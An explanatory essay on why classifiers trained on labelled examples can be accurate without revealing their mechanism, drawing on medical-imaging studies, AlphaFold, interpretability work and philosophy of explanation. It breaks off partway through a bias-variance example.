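# Classifiers that predict without explaining: why labelled data can give accuracy but no account of the mechanism

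## What a labelled dataset and an accuracy figure tell you

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort emails into "spam" and "not spam", or pictures of handwritten digits into the numbers 0 to 9. Programmers can write such a function by hand as a list of rules. In machine learning, they instead write a program that fits the function to examples people have already labelled. Classifiers made this way often do well on new cases, but nobody, including their makers, can say why their answers are right. This is largely because a label records the right answer but not what makes it right, and the usual tests only compare the classifier's answers with the labels.

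### Labelled pairs and training

A labelled dataset is a collection of pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y, the label, is the answer a model should give for it. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* (Räz and Beisbart, 2022) uses the standard teaching example, MNIST. Each x is a greyscale image of a handwritten digit, 28 pixels by 28, and each y is the digit that a human reader sees in it. MNIST has 60,000 pairs for training and 10,000 for testing. In other datasets the label comes from a laboratory result, from what happened to a patient a year later, or from a user who pressed "report spam", and any error in that source can make the label wrong.

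Let f be the correct assignment of digits to images, and g the function that the computer learns. Nobody has written down a rule for f. Räz and Beisbart contrast it with the factorial function, for which a short recipe gives the output for every possible input. People know f only through the labelled examples, which cover a tiny fraction of the possible images. Even if each of the 784 pixels could only be black or white, there would be 2^784 possible images, or about 10^236.

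The learned function g contains adjustable numbers, its parameters, which in a neural network mostly go by the name of weights. Training adjusts them to reduce errors on the pairs. The program starts from random weights, runs a small batch of training inputs through g, and computes a loss L, a number that grows as the answers stray from the labels. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for each weight w, meaning how fast L would rise if that one weight rose slightly. The program moves every weight a small step against its slope,

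w_new = w_old − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step, and then takes the next batch. Engineers call the procedure stochastic gradient descent. It uses the images, the labels and the size of the errors. No step in it needs a description of what makes a seven a seven.

### Why the weights are visible but not readable

Anyone who has the file for a finished model can inspect everything in it. For example, a small network for MNIST with 784 inputs, one middle layer of 100 units and 10 outputs has 79,510 parameters. A person with the file can print them all, do the arithmetic by hand for a given image, and get the same answer as the computer.

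You can still learn very little from the printout. A weight of 0.04 between one pixel and one middle unit has no meaning alone, because its effect on the answer depends on the other pixels feeding that unit and on what the output layer does with the result. Large models are much harder to understand. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes networks with billions of weights, whose developers design the rules of training but not the behaviour that emerges, and calls the result "a dense web of connections that no human can easily decipher". Looking at single neurons doesn't help much either because, according to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), they activate in unpredictable patterns that match no human concept. One hypothesis is that this happens because of superposition, in which an ordinary dense network approximates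 the computations of a much larger one, so that each neuron has several functions.

Researchers can make some networks easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained so that most of their weights are zero, each then cut down to the parts it needs for one simple behaviour. What remained often contained neurons that corresponded to natural concepts, with few connections between them. The paper also reports that sparser weights make a model easier to interpret but less capable, and that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge.

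### Testing on examples kept out of training

People cannot check a large model by reading it, so they check its answers. Its answers on the training data are poor evidence, because a program that merely stored all 60,000 MNIST training images with their labels would score 100% on them but could not classify a new image. Neural networks can do something close to this. Räz and Beisbart describe an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues randomly shuffled the labels of standard image datasets, so that the labels had nothing to do with the pictures, and trained networks on the result. The networks still did well on the training images but failed on the test images, because there was no pattern to carry over.

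The figure that matters is therefore held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples kept out of training. A model can't score well on these examples purely by memorising the training data. The figure is reliable only if developers have used the test set once, or nearly so. If they try a hundred models on it and keep the best, they will be selecting partly for luck.

Accuracy can also mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Take 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. A classifier that answers "healthy" for everybody is right 900 times, which makes it 90% accurate, and it finds none of the ill. Now take a classifier that does some work, with these results on the same people:

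| | Answer "ill" | Answer "healthy" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually ill | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Actually healthy | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |

Its accuracy is (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. By that measure it is slightly worse than the classifier that never finds anyone.

Two other measures give the accuracy for ill and healthy people separately. Sensitivity is the share of ill people the classifier marks as ill, here 80 / 100 = 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy people it marks as healthy, here 810 / 900 = 90%. A classifier that always answers "healthy" has a sensitivity of 0% and a specificity of 100%. A doctor will also want to know what share of the people marked as ill really are ill, which here is 80 / 170, or about 47%.

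Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody chooses the threshold above which it counts as "ill". Suppose the scores in the example fall into three bands. Of the ill people, 50 score high, 30 medium and 20 low; of the healthy, 9 score high, 81 medium and 810 low. The table above counts both high and medium scores as "ill". If the hospital counts only high scores, the same model's accuracy rises from 89% to 94.1% and its specificity rises to 99%, but its sensitivity drops to 50%, which means it misses half of the ill people.

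AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. Random scoring gives about 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The example has 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. The ill person scores higher in 68,850 of them and the two tie in 19,080, so the AUROC is (68,850 + 9,540) / 90,000, or about 0.87. The constant answer "healthy" gives everyone the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

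### The assumption behind every figure

All these numbers describe the test cases. Using them to forecast performance on future cases assumes that those cases will come from the same population and be measured and labelled in the same way. Even then, chance makes the figures uncertain. A sensitivity of 80% measured in 100 ill people has a standard error of four percentage points, so the true value could easily be 74% or 86%.

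A change of population can do far more damage. If the classifier in the table moves from a clinic to a general screening programme where 10 people in 1,000 are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it will mark 8 ill people and 99 healthy ones of every 1,000 people screened. Its accuracy is 89.9%, almost unchanged, but only about 7% of the people it marks are ill, compared with 47% in the clinic.

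Sensitivity and specificity may not hold either. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of mechanistic reasoning in quantitative medicine, lists ordinary ways in which a predictive model that works today may fail tomorrow: the population changes, a measurement protocol shifts, a new pathogen emerges. The argument there is that people who do not know why the model worked cannot adapt it, and have to retrain it from scratch. That is a claim about medical practice in general and not a measured result, but the first half of it follows from what a test is. A held-out set taken from the same hospital in the same year cannot reveal that the model leans on something peculiar to that hospital and that year. (Such features, called shortcuts, and the changes that expose them, called distribution shift, need a fuller treatment of their own.)

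### What an average can hide

Even when the test cases are the right ones, very different patterns of error can produce the same average score. A benchmark from November 2026 is a clear example. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Language models write free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes, but the scoring works as it does for a classifier, because each question has a reference answer and the usual headline figure is the share that the model gets right. Most of the test set is also held out in the strict sense, since 432 of the 544 questions are private (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

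The questions come in 136 families of four, each built from one seed question and three close variants, so Kelly and colleagues could score the same models in two ways. On a single try per question, the top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly. The stricter score gives credit for a family only if the model is right every time. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that this takes 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of the four questions. By that rule the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five had the ability to solve every family, since each did so at least once. When the requirement rose from one success per family to success every time, the most consistent of the 18 models dropped 7.6 percentage points and the least consistent dropped 80.1.

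Accuracy is bound to drop when all 16 answers in a family must be right. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would get a whole family right about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The measured figures are much higher, so the errors must cluster, with the models dependable on most families and unreliable on some. Kelly and colleagues found that visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A user who saw only "97%" could not tell whether to expect a rare slip anywhere or repeated trouble with counting objects in pictures.

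Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The set therefore overrepresents questions that models get wrong, so the numbers are not error rates for everyday use. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, below the best models.

The stricter score better describes what the models do, but it still compares outputs with labels. It doesn't show what happens inside a model when it miscounts the mugs.

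### The model mechanism and the world mechanism

Someone who asks why a classifier is right may be asking about the model mechanism, the computation inside the trained model that turns an input into an answer, or about the world mechanism, the process in the world that makes the label true of the input. A good answer to either question would provide mechanistic insight, which means knowing the parts of a process and how they interact well enough to say what would happen if one of them were different.

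Suppose a simple spam filter starts each message with a score of −1.0. It adds 1.5 if the message contains the word "free" and 1.0 if it contains "unsubscribe", and subtracts 2.0 if it contains "meeting". It then converts the total into a probability of spam with a standard formula, the logistic function. A message with "free" and "unsubscribe" but not "meeting" totals 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of spam. Without "free", the total is 0 and the probability is 50%. The starting score, the word weights and the logistic function are the model's complete mechanism.

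People who train a spam filter on labelled emails learn nothing from it about why spam exists. Spam can be profitable because sending a message costs almost nothing, so a handful of buyers can pay for millions of emails. Its wording depends on what sells and what gets past filters. Deleting the word "free" changes the filter's score, but the message is just as unwanted. A charge of one cent per email would probably stop a good deal of spam without changing any of the filter's weights.

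Someone can also understand the fraud without understanding the classifier. A fraud investigator may know the trade thoroughly, including who writes the messages and how the money comes in, and could predict how such a charge would affect it. But if a neural network with a hundred million weights replaced the simple filter, the investigator would have no idea how it arrives at its scores, and the engineer who trained it probably wouldn't either. The network might still have the highest held-out accuracy of any filter on the market.

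The two questions also call for different attitudes to the model. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes auditing a model from using it to learn about a phenomenon. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against known answers or standards. The auditor may also care about details with no counterpart in the world, such as one element of the network or the model's response to an impossible combination of inputs. A scientist learning from the model has to trust it to some degree, and cares only about properties that can be interpreted in terms of the phenomenon. The paper recommends several rounds of auditing before anyone draws scientific conclusions.

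The model mechanism and the world mechanism are different, but knowing one can help us learn the other. Räz and Beisbart argue that understanding a network better, together with some background knowledge of its subject, can reduce uncertainty about how the network relates to the world. For instance, an engineer might discover that the large spam filter relies heavily on the sending server's time zone, and could then ask the investigator whether spammers have any reason to stay in that time zone.

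## Tasks with labelled examples but no known rule

Developers usually train a classifier on examples because they cannot write the rule. "No known rule" can mean several things. People may do the task well without being able to say how. Scientists may know the laws that determine the answer, but applying them takes too much computation. In other tasks, nobody knows which features of the input indicate the answer, and there may be no rule short enough for a person to follow.

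A labelled dataset can exist in all these cases because whoever records the answer doesn't need to know how to work it out from the input.

### Skills that people cannot put into words

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell", and gave recognising faces as one example. Most people can pick out a friend in a crowd, but they can't describe how in a way that would let a stranger do the same. Polanyi acknowledged that police had begun to help witnesses communicate what they knew by having them assemble a good likeness from pictures of noses, mouths and other features. But he argued that witnesses still couldn't say how they matched the face they remembered to the pictures.

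Handwriting is also hard to capture in rules, though schoolchildren read nearly all of it without trouble. Suppose a programmer defines a 7 as a horizontal stroke with a slanting stroke running down from its right end. Some people add a crossbar, some write a 1 with a flag long enough to fit the definition, and some round the corner into a curve when they write quickly. The programmer can add a clause for each problem, but new handwriting will keep producing others.

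The computer scientist Leslie Valiant built a theory around such skills. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) he defined learning as "the phenomenon of knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming". He limited the theory to recognising whether a concept applies to given data, and counted a concept as learned once the learner has worked out a program for recognising it that nobody supplied. The definition doesn't require anyone to be able to explain the program. (Valiant's formal guarantee, about when such learning is feasible, is a separate matter.)

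For these tasks, people label the examples by using a skill they can't state as a rule. In *DeepFace*, Taigman and colleagues (2014) trained a network on 4.4 million photographs of 4,030 Facebook users, each labelled with the person's identity. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, the network was right about 97.4% of the time, almost as often as humans. People know that two photographs match because the same person was in front of the camera, but they can't state the procedure they use to recognise a match.

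### Known laws that are too costly to compute

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular three-dimensional shape. The physics of its atoms is well understood, so in principle a computer could calculate the shape from the sequence of amino acids. In practice, atoms vibrate so fast that a simulation has to advance in steps of about two femtoseconds (two millionths of a billionth of a second). Simulating one millisecond of folding takes about 500 billion steps, each of which requires calculating the forces on thousands of atoms, and many proteins take longer than a millisecond to fold. Trying every shape is even less practical, because a chain of 100 amino acids would have 3^100 possible shapes, or about 5 × 10^47, even if each link could take only three positions.

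AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids the simulation. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) describes a neural network trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. The labels were the positions of atoms, which laboratories had determined over decades with X-rays, electron microscopes and magnetic resonance. The network outputs coordinates rather than a class, but it is trained in the same way as a classifier. It also receives related sequences from other species, because two positions that tend to mutate together are often in contact in the folded protein. In a 2020 competition on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, its median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

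AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape, but it doesn't explain which part folds first, how long folding takes or why some proteins misfold. Its training labels contained no record of any of this. *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (Outeiral et al., 2022) tested whether the intermediate shapes produced by AlphaFold and seven other programs resemble real folding pathways. The shapes contained some information about the pathways, but a trivial classifier using features such as chain length predicted the pathways better.

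### Properties that people can measure but not derive

Chemists have no rule for smell comparable to those that predict a note's pitch from its frequency and, roughly, a light's colour from its wavelength. The two mirror-image forms of carvone contain the same atoms joined in the same order, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. Molecules are known to bind to about 400 types of receptor in the human nose, and the brain interprets the combined response. But for most of those receptors, researchers don't know which molecules activate them, so they can't calculate a smell from a molecule's structure.

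They can, however, ask people to sniff. Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A principal odor map unifies diverse tasks in olfactory perception*, took about 5,000 molecules from perfumery catalogues, in which experts had described each one with words such as "fruity" or "musky". They trained a neural network that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. They then asked a trained panel of 15 people to rate 400 molecules that the network had not seen. For 53% of the molecules tested, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the typical panellist's was. This is strong evidence that a regular relationship between structure and smell exists, though it doesn't provide a statement of that relationship that a chemist could use without the network. (Other researchers have used similar models to search for antibiotics.)

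### Sex from photographs of the retina

Chemists expected a molecule's structure to determine its smell, but ophthalmologists, who have examined retinas since the mid-1800s, had no reason to think a retinal photograph would reveal a patient's sex.

Poplin and colleagues (2018), who were mainly interested in heart disease, trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients to predict several facts about each patient, including sex, in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*. Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) report in *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* that the network predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.97 on both test sets, one British and one American. It predicted smoking much less well, with an AUROC of 0.71, although smoking is known to damage blood vessels.

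The labels came from records, so nobody had to look at an eye to produce them. UK Biobank, the research project behind the British photographs, took each volunteer's sex from a central registry, and some volunteers updated the entry. Betzler and colleagues did the same task in Singapore with 172,170 photographs and labels from national identity cards. Their model reached 0.94 using all of a person's photographs together and 0.87 on single photographs.

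Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, cite an earlier experiment in which ophthalmologists did no better than chance at this task. They also compare models from several teams. Those trained on two or three thousand photographs mostly scored between 0.7 and 0.75, one trained on 173,819 scored 0.93, and the network of Poplin and colleagues, trained on 1,779,020, scored 0.97. The teams tested on different patients, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the signal is hard to find without a great many examples. In their own study, Delavari and colleagues matched men and women with diabetic eye disease for age, ethnicity, severity of disease and blood sugar. Their best model still scored 0.75, so those factors are unlikely to account for the whole signal.

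Researchers have since looked for the features responsible, with partial success. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes those features as still elusive and reports that a formula using 42 hand-measured properties of the retina gets the sex right 80.4% of the time. It contrasts this with 97% accuracy for deep learning, but that figure was an AUROC of 0.97, not an accuracy, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks.

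### Race from medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained standard networks to predict a patient's race from x-rays, which radiologists generally assumed held no information about it. The networks reached AUROCs of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest x-rays from three American collections, and 0.91 to 0.98 on x-rays from hospitals outside their training data. Networks could also predict race from other images, including chest CT scans, x-rays of the hand and neck, and mammograms. Mammograms gave the lowest AUROC, 0.81, but *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* later reported 0.95.

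The labels were patients' self-reported races. Gichoya and colleagues define race as a social, political and legal construct, and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. A label is true because of what the patient reported, not because of anything in the chest. It is unclear which of the many things that correlate with a patient's answer shows up in the image.

In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked three radiologists, each with more than ten years' experience of chest imaging, to judge race from 480 chest x-rays. The radiologists did barely better than guessing. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the internal activity of a diagnostic model that had never received race labels. This classifier identified Black patients with an AUROC of 0.78.

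#### Explanations that Gichoya and colleagues tested

Gichoya and colleagues tested possible explanations in two ways. They tried to predict race from a suspected factor without the image, and a low score counts against that factor. They also tried to predict race from images after removing the factor from the images or the patient group, and here a high score counts against it.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUROC |
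|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast tissue | Predict race from breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57 and 0.61 in two collections |
| Disease | Use only x-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest parts of the x-ray | 0.94 and 0.96 in two collections |
| Several at once | Predict race from age, sex, disease and body size | 0.64 to 0.65 |

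None of these comes close to explaining the results. The networks also did about equally well on men and women and across age groups, and they still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

The researchers acknowledge that clipping the brightest areas may have left some bone visible. They also report that a network trained on data with diseases equally distributed scored only 0.75, which fits less well with their other results. Balancing a dataset often means discarding much of it, which could lower the score by itself, but the result still makes disease a more plausible partial explanation than it appears from the table.

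#### Results on degraded images

The researchers then damaged the images to find out where the information was. When a filter removed the broad shapes and kept only fine detail, the networks could still predict race long after the images had become so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were x-rays. A filter that removed fine detail also left performance high until the damage was severe. Shrinking the images to 160 × 160 pixels kept the AUROC above 0.95, and even at 4 × 4 pixels the networks did better than chance. Adding noise lowered the AUROC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

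No particular part of the body was essential for predicting race. The researchers divided the x-rays into a grid of nine squares, and in most cases a single square worked almost as well as the whole image. Networks could predict race from the lungs alone, but did better with everything except the lungs. *An investigation into the causes of race bias* reports a similar result for magnetic resonance scans of the heart. Accuracy stayed high when researchers removed the heart from the picture and fell when they cropped the picture tightly around it. These networks seemed to rely mostly on fat under the skin and on image artefacts.

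#### What later work has explained

Gichoya and colleagues argued that, within each of two of their collections, patients were imaged in the same places by the same processes, presumably regardless of race. Lotter (2024) cast doubt on that assumption in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, showing that how a hospital takes and processes an x-ray influences the race that a model predicts, partly because these settings are distributed unequally across racial groups in the data. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, summarise the follow-up research and list view position as a major contributor. View position means, for example, whether the beam enters through the patient's back, as in a standard x-ray, or through the chest, as is usual with a portable bedside machine.

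The brightness of the image also holds some information about race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced each x-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removes all shapes. From these counts alone, their best model separated Black patients from everyone else with an AUROC of 0.77 on images pooled from four sources. Without the largest source, the same method scored 0.66. Black patients supplied about 18% of the images in that source and 40% in the others, so the model may have gained accuracy partly by detecting where an image came from. However, a different model scored 0.73 on the same task within a single institution.

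Burns and colleagues also tested full images from one model of scanner, with the voltage and exposure held within set limits. The AUROC was 0.99 with or without those limits, so such machine settings can't be the whole explanation, though the test did not separately control for view position.

Another possibility is that networks detect race indirectly, through other characteristics. Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, tested this with ultrasound videos of the heart, in which race was much harder to predict than sex. They built training sets in which they controlled how strongly race was related to sex or age. At one extreme, all the white patients were men and all the others were women. As they strengthened the relationship, the AUROC for race rose from 0.53 to 0.85, about what the model achieved for sex or age itself.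 This shows that a network can predict race through a confounder, a third factor related to both the image and the label. It doesn't show that the chest x-ray models do so, and age and sex are unlikely confounders there because they contributed so little in the tests by Gichoya and colleagues.

Attempts to describe the cues in words have been less convincing. In *RadDiff*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a system that proposes descriptions of how two sets of x-rays differ. When they compared x-rays of white and Asian patients, the system mostly listed medical devices and procedures, such as the position of an implanted port's tip, and they concluded that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction. The evidence is too weak to support this conclusion, because the classifier they examined was only about 75% accurate and they did not remove the listed features to see whether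 its performance fell. A system that describes x-rays in medical language is also unlikely to report a faint difference in texture.

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) gives an example of a plausible explanation that did not fit a model's behaviour. The researchers generated altered x-rays to see which changes affected the model's prediction, and found that a higher collarbone made it less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Their expert panel suspected that view position was the cause, since portable x-rays tend to show the collarbone higher, but in that case they would have expected the opposite effect.

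Sutariya and Petersen tried to suppress the racial signal in models trained to diagnose disease. Cropping x-rays to the area around the lungs lowered the AUROC for race from 0.623 to 0.593 on images from another hospital, but made no difference on images from the original hospital. They note that a model that can reveal race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis. Published work explains part of the signal in chest x-rays, but nobody has yet listed features that together match the networks' performance.

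### When there may be no short rule

A trained network's weights are a rule, but people who say that no rule is known usually mean one that a person could read and follow, and there may be no such rule.

Most possible classifications have no short rule. There are 2^(2^784) ways to sort the 2^784 possible black-and-white images of MNIST's size into two classes, but fewer than 2^1,000,000 programs shorter than a million bits, so almost none of these classifications can be computed by a program that short. Useful classifications are far more regular than random ones, because otherwise training on examples would not help with new cases. But a regular pattern can still take a long description. For example, a few rules cover the pronunciation of many English words, but "though", "tough" and "cough" have to be listed separately.

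A classification may also depend on many weak cues at once. Suppose that two groups of patients differ slightly in k independent features. Each feature follows a bell curve in both groups, and the averages differ by d standard deviations. The best combination of the features then has

AUROC = Φ(d · √(k/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If d is 0.27, a single feature gives an AUROC of about 0.58, hardly better than guessing. A hundred of them together give about 0.97. Someone who tested the features one at a time would reject each as an explanation, and a full account would have to list all hundred.

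This could partly explain how classifiers predict race from chest x-rays, but the simplest version doesn't fit the results. If a hundred independent cues were spread evenly over the image, one ninth of it would contain about eleven, and a classifier given only that part would have an AUROC of about 0.74. Gichoya and colleagues found almost no drop in most cases. The cues therefore probably repeat across the image, as a texture or an image-processing effect would. A repeated cue might have a fairly short description that nobody has found yet.

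## What an explanation adds to a prediction

A prediction is a claim about a case that nobody has checked yet, such as "this email is spam" or "there will be a storm tonight". An explanation is an account of why or how something is so. A person who understands why a bridge collapsed has an explanation and can use it, for instance to say which repair would have saved the bridge.

An accurate classifier supplies predictions. Whether it also supplies explanations depends on how the two are related, which philosophers have debated since the 1940s.

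### Hempel and Oppenheim's symmetry thesis

Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that explanations and predictions have the same logical form. On their account, people explain an event by deducing it from true statements that include at least one general law. Suppose a water pipe bursts on a cold night. Water expands when it freezes, the pipe was full and sealed, its walls were too weak to hold the ice, and the temperature fell to −10 °C. Someone who knew these facts could deduce the burst from them, either to predict it the evening before or to explain it the next morning.

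If this symmetry thesis is right, every good explanation could have served as a prediction, and every good prediction becomes an explanation once the event has happened. Hempel continued to defend the first claim but came to treat the second as an open question. He also accepted explanations based on statistical laws, which make an event highly probable rather than certain.

Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, argues that neural networks can predict how brain cells respond to images without giving scientists an understanding of those cells, because the networks don't show why the cells respond that way. On Chirimuuta's reading, a follower of Hempel would have to conclude that scientists do understand the cells, because the networks find very accurate statistical regularities, even though nobody can read those regularities out of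 the weights.

### Counterexamples to the thesis

When a barometer's reading drops sharply, a storm often follows. People can use this pattern to predict storms, but the barometer doesn't explain them. Falling air pressure affects both the instrument and the weather. If you put the barometer in a sealed chamber and pump out the air, its reading will drop and the weather will stay the same.

Sylvain Bromberger's example of a flagpole is harder to dismiss, because it involves exact laws. Suppose the pole is 12 metres high and the sun stands about 37 degrees above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so

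height = shadow × tan(37°) ≈ shadow × 0.75,

and the shadow is 16 metres long. You can calculate the shadow from the height or the height from the shadow, and both deductions meet Hempel and Oppenheim's conditions. But only the height explains the shadow. The pole is 12 metres high because somebody ordered a pole of that height.

A deduction can also include irrelevant facts. Henry Kyburg imagined a magician who casts a spell on some table salt. All salt under the spell dissolves in water, so anyone can deduce that this sample will dissolve, but it would also dissolve without the spell.

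Other examples suggest that people can explain things they couldn't have predicted. Michael Scriven pointed out that only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but most people with untreated syphilis never do. A doctor can explain a case of paresis by the earlier infection, but would usually have been wrong to predict it. Hempel replied that the infection is only part of an explanation, and that a complete one would include whatever distinguishes the patients who develop the disease. This defence is reasonable, but it means many of the explanations doctors give are incomplete.

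### Interventions and mechanisms

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers an account of why a flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but not the reverse. Woodward argues that an explanation lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The relevant differences come from interventions, which change one variable from outside so that any effect on the outcome has to pass through that variable. If you cut three metres off the pole, the shadow shrinks to 12 metres. If you shorten the shadow with a floodlight, the pole stays the same height. The equation is the same in both cases, but it predicts the results of interventions only when it is used to calculate the shadow's length from the pole's height.

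Deleting a word from an email to see how a spam filter's score changes is also an intervention, but only on the model's input, so the result shows how the model works. Chirimuuta describes a case closer to what Woodward asks for, because experimenters choose the images an animal sees. A network trained on the resulting data can predict how a brain cell would have responded to a different image, but it doesn't show the steps between the eye and the cell. Chirimuuta leaves open whether such predictions are enough for an explanation in Woodward's sense.

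Other philosophers think an explanation should include those steps. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), describe a mechanism as a set of parts and activities, organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. For example, a common type of barometer contains a sealed metal capsule with most of the air removed. When the pressure outside falls, the capsule expands and pushes a lever, which turns the needle. This description covers the parts, what each does and how they are connected. From it, a reader can also tell that the needle will stop moving if the lever comes loose.

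People can know the result of an intervention without knowing the mechanism. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for decades before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances that make nerves more sensitive to pain. Someone can also have a complete parts list for an engine without knowing what would happen if one part failed. Mechanistic insight requires both kinds of knowledge.

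### A checklist for mechanistic insight

A correct explanation doesn't help a person who can't follow it. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* combines several philosophical accounts of understanding into a list of conditions. The person needs an explanation that is correct, at least in its main points, and contains nothing irrelevant. They must also accept it, have good reasons to, and be able to draw conclusions from it. Henk de Regt, whose account Chirimuuta adopts, adds that scientists should be able to see roughly what follows from a theory without doing exact calculations.

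These conditions and the earlier counterexamples suggest seven questions to ask about any classifier.

| Question | The mistake it helps to avoid |
|---|---|
| Is the account about the model mechanism or the world mechanism? | Treating a fact about the model as a fact about the world |
| What are the parts, and what does each one do? | Accepting a bare rule from inputs to answers |
| How do the parts connect, from start to finish? | Accepting an unordered list of important features |
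| What would happen if someone changed one part? | Treating a barometer as the cause of a storm |
| Does everything in the account make a difference? | Including the magician's spell |
| What evidence shows that the process really works this way? | Accepting a story because it sounds plausible |
| Can a person use the account without running the model? | Confusing access to a predictor with understanding |

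The three-word spam filter described earlier does well on all seven questions as an account of how the model works, but it fails the second question as an account of why messages are spam, because the word "free" isn't part of the process that makes a message unwanted.

The network that predicts sex from retinal photographs does badly on both counts because the features it uses are still largely unknown. Its high AUROC is a good reason to investigate the seven questions, but we can't use it to answer any of them.

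### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians have had a similar argument. Leo Breiman, in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), pictured nature as a box that turns inputs x into outcomes y. One culture assumes a particular kind of process inside the box, such as a linear equation with random noise, and uses data to estimate its parameters. The other treats the inside as complex and unknown, looks for any function that predicts y from x, and judges it by its accuracy on new cases. Breiman estimated that 98% of statisticians belonged to the first culture.

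Statisticians often interpret the coefficients of a fitted linear equation as facts about nature, but Breiman pointed out that their conclusions are about the model's mechanism. If the equation imitates nature badly, the conclusions may be wrong, however easy they are to read. He argued that a more accurate predictor gives more reliable information about the underlying process, even if it is harder to interpret.

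His warning about coefficients is sound, but predictive accuracy alone doesn't solve the problem, as the barometer shows. In a published comment on the paper, David Cox objected that people often need predictions for conditions quite different from those in the data. For example, he asked how a 10% cut in the medical use of x-rays would affect the number of cancers. That is a question about an intervention, and a model can be accurate on held-out cases without being able to answer it.

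Galit Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) argues that explaining and predicting call for different choices throughout a study. Researchers testing a causal explanation choose variables because a theory gives them a role, while those who want to predict can use anything that will be available in time, including a barometer reading, which predicts a storm without causing it. The two groups should also judge their models differently, because the model closest to the truth doesn't always make the best predictions.

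### How a false model can out-predict a true one

Suppose researchers randomly assign patients to a drug or a placebo. The drug lowers blood pressure by 2 points on average. Within each group, blood pressure has a standard deviation of 10 points. The researchers want to predict the blood pressure of a new patient whose treatment they know.

Of the two models, the true one uses a separate average for each group, and the false one uses a single average for everybody, as if the drug did nothing.

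For any such model, the expected squared error of a prediction has three components:

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (E[f̂(x)] − f(x))² + Var(f̂(x)).

Here y is the new patient's blood pressure, f(x) is the true average for patients on treatment x, and f̂(x) is the model's prediction. E is the average over new patients and over all the training samples the researchers might have drawn. The noise, σ², is the variation among patients on the same treatment, which neither model can predict. The bias, E[f̂(x)] − f(x), is how far off the model would be on average over many training samples. The variance, Var(f̂(x)), measures how much its predictions would change from one training sample to another.

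In this example, the noise variance is 10² = 100. The true model has no bias, but it estimates each group's average from only half of the patients, so with n patients per group its variance is 100/n. The single average lies midway between the two group averages, so it is wrong by 1 point for each group, but it uses all the patients and its variance is only 100/(2n).

| Patients per group | Model | Noise | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
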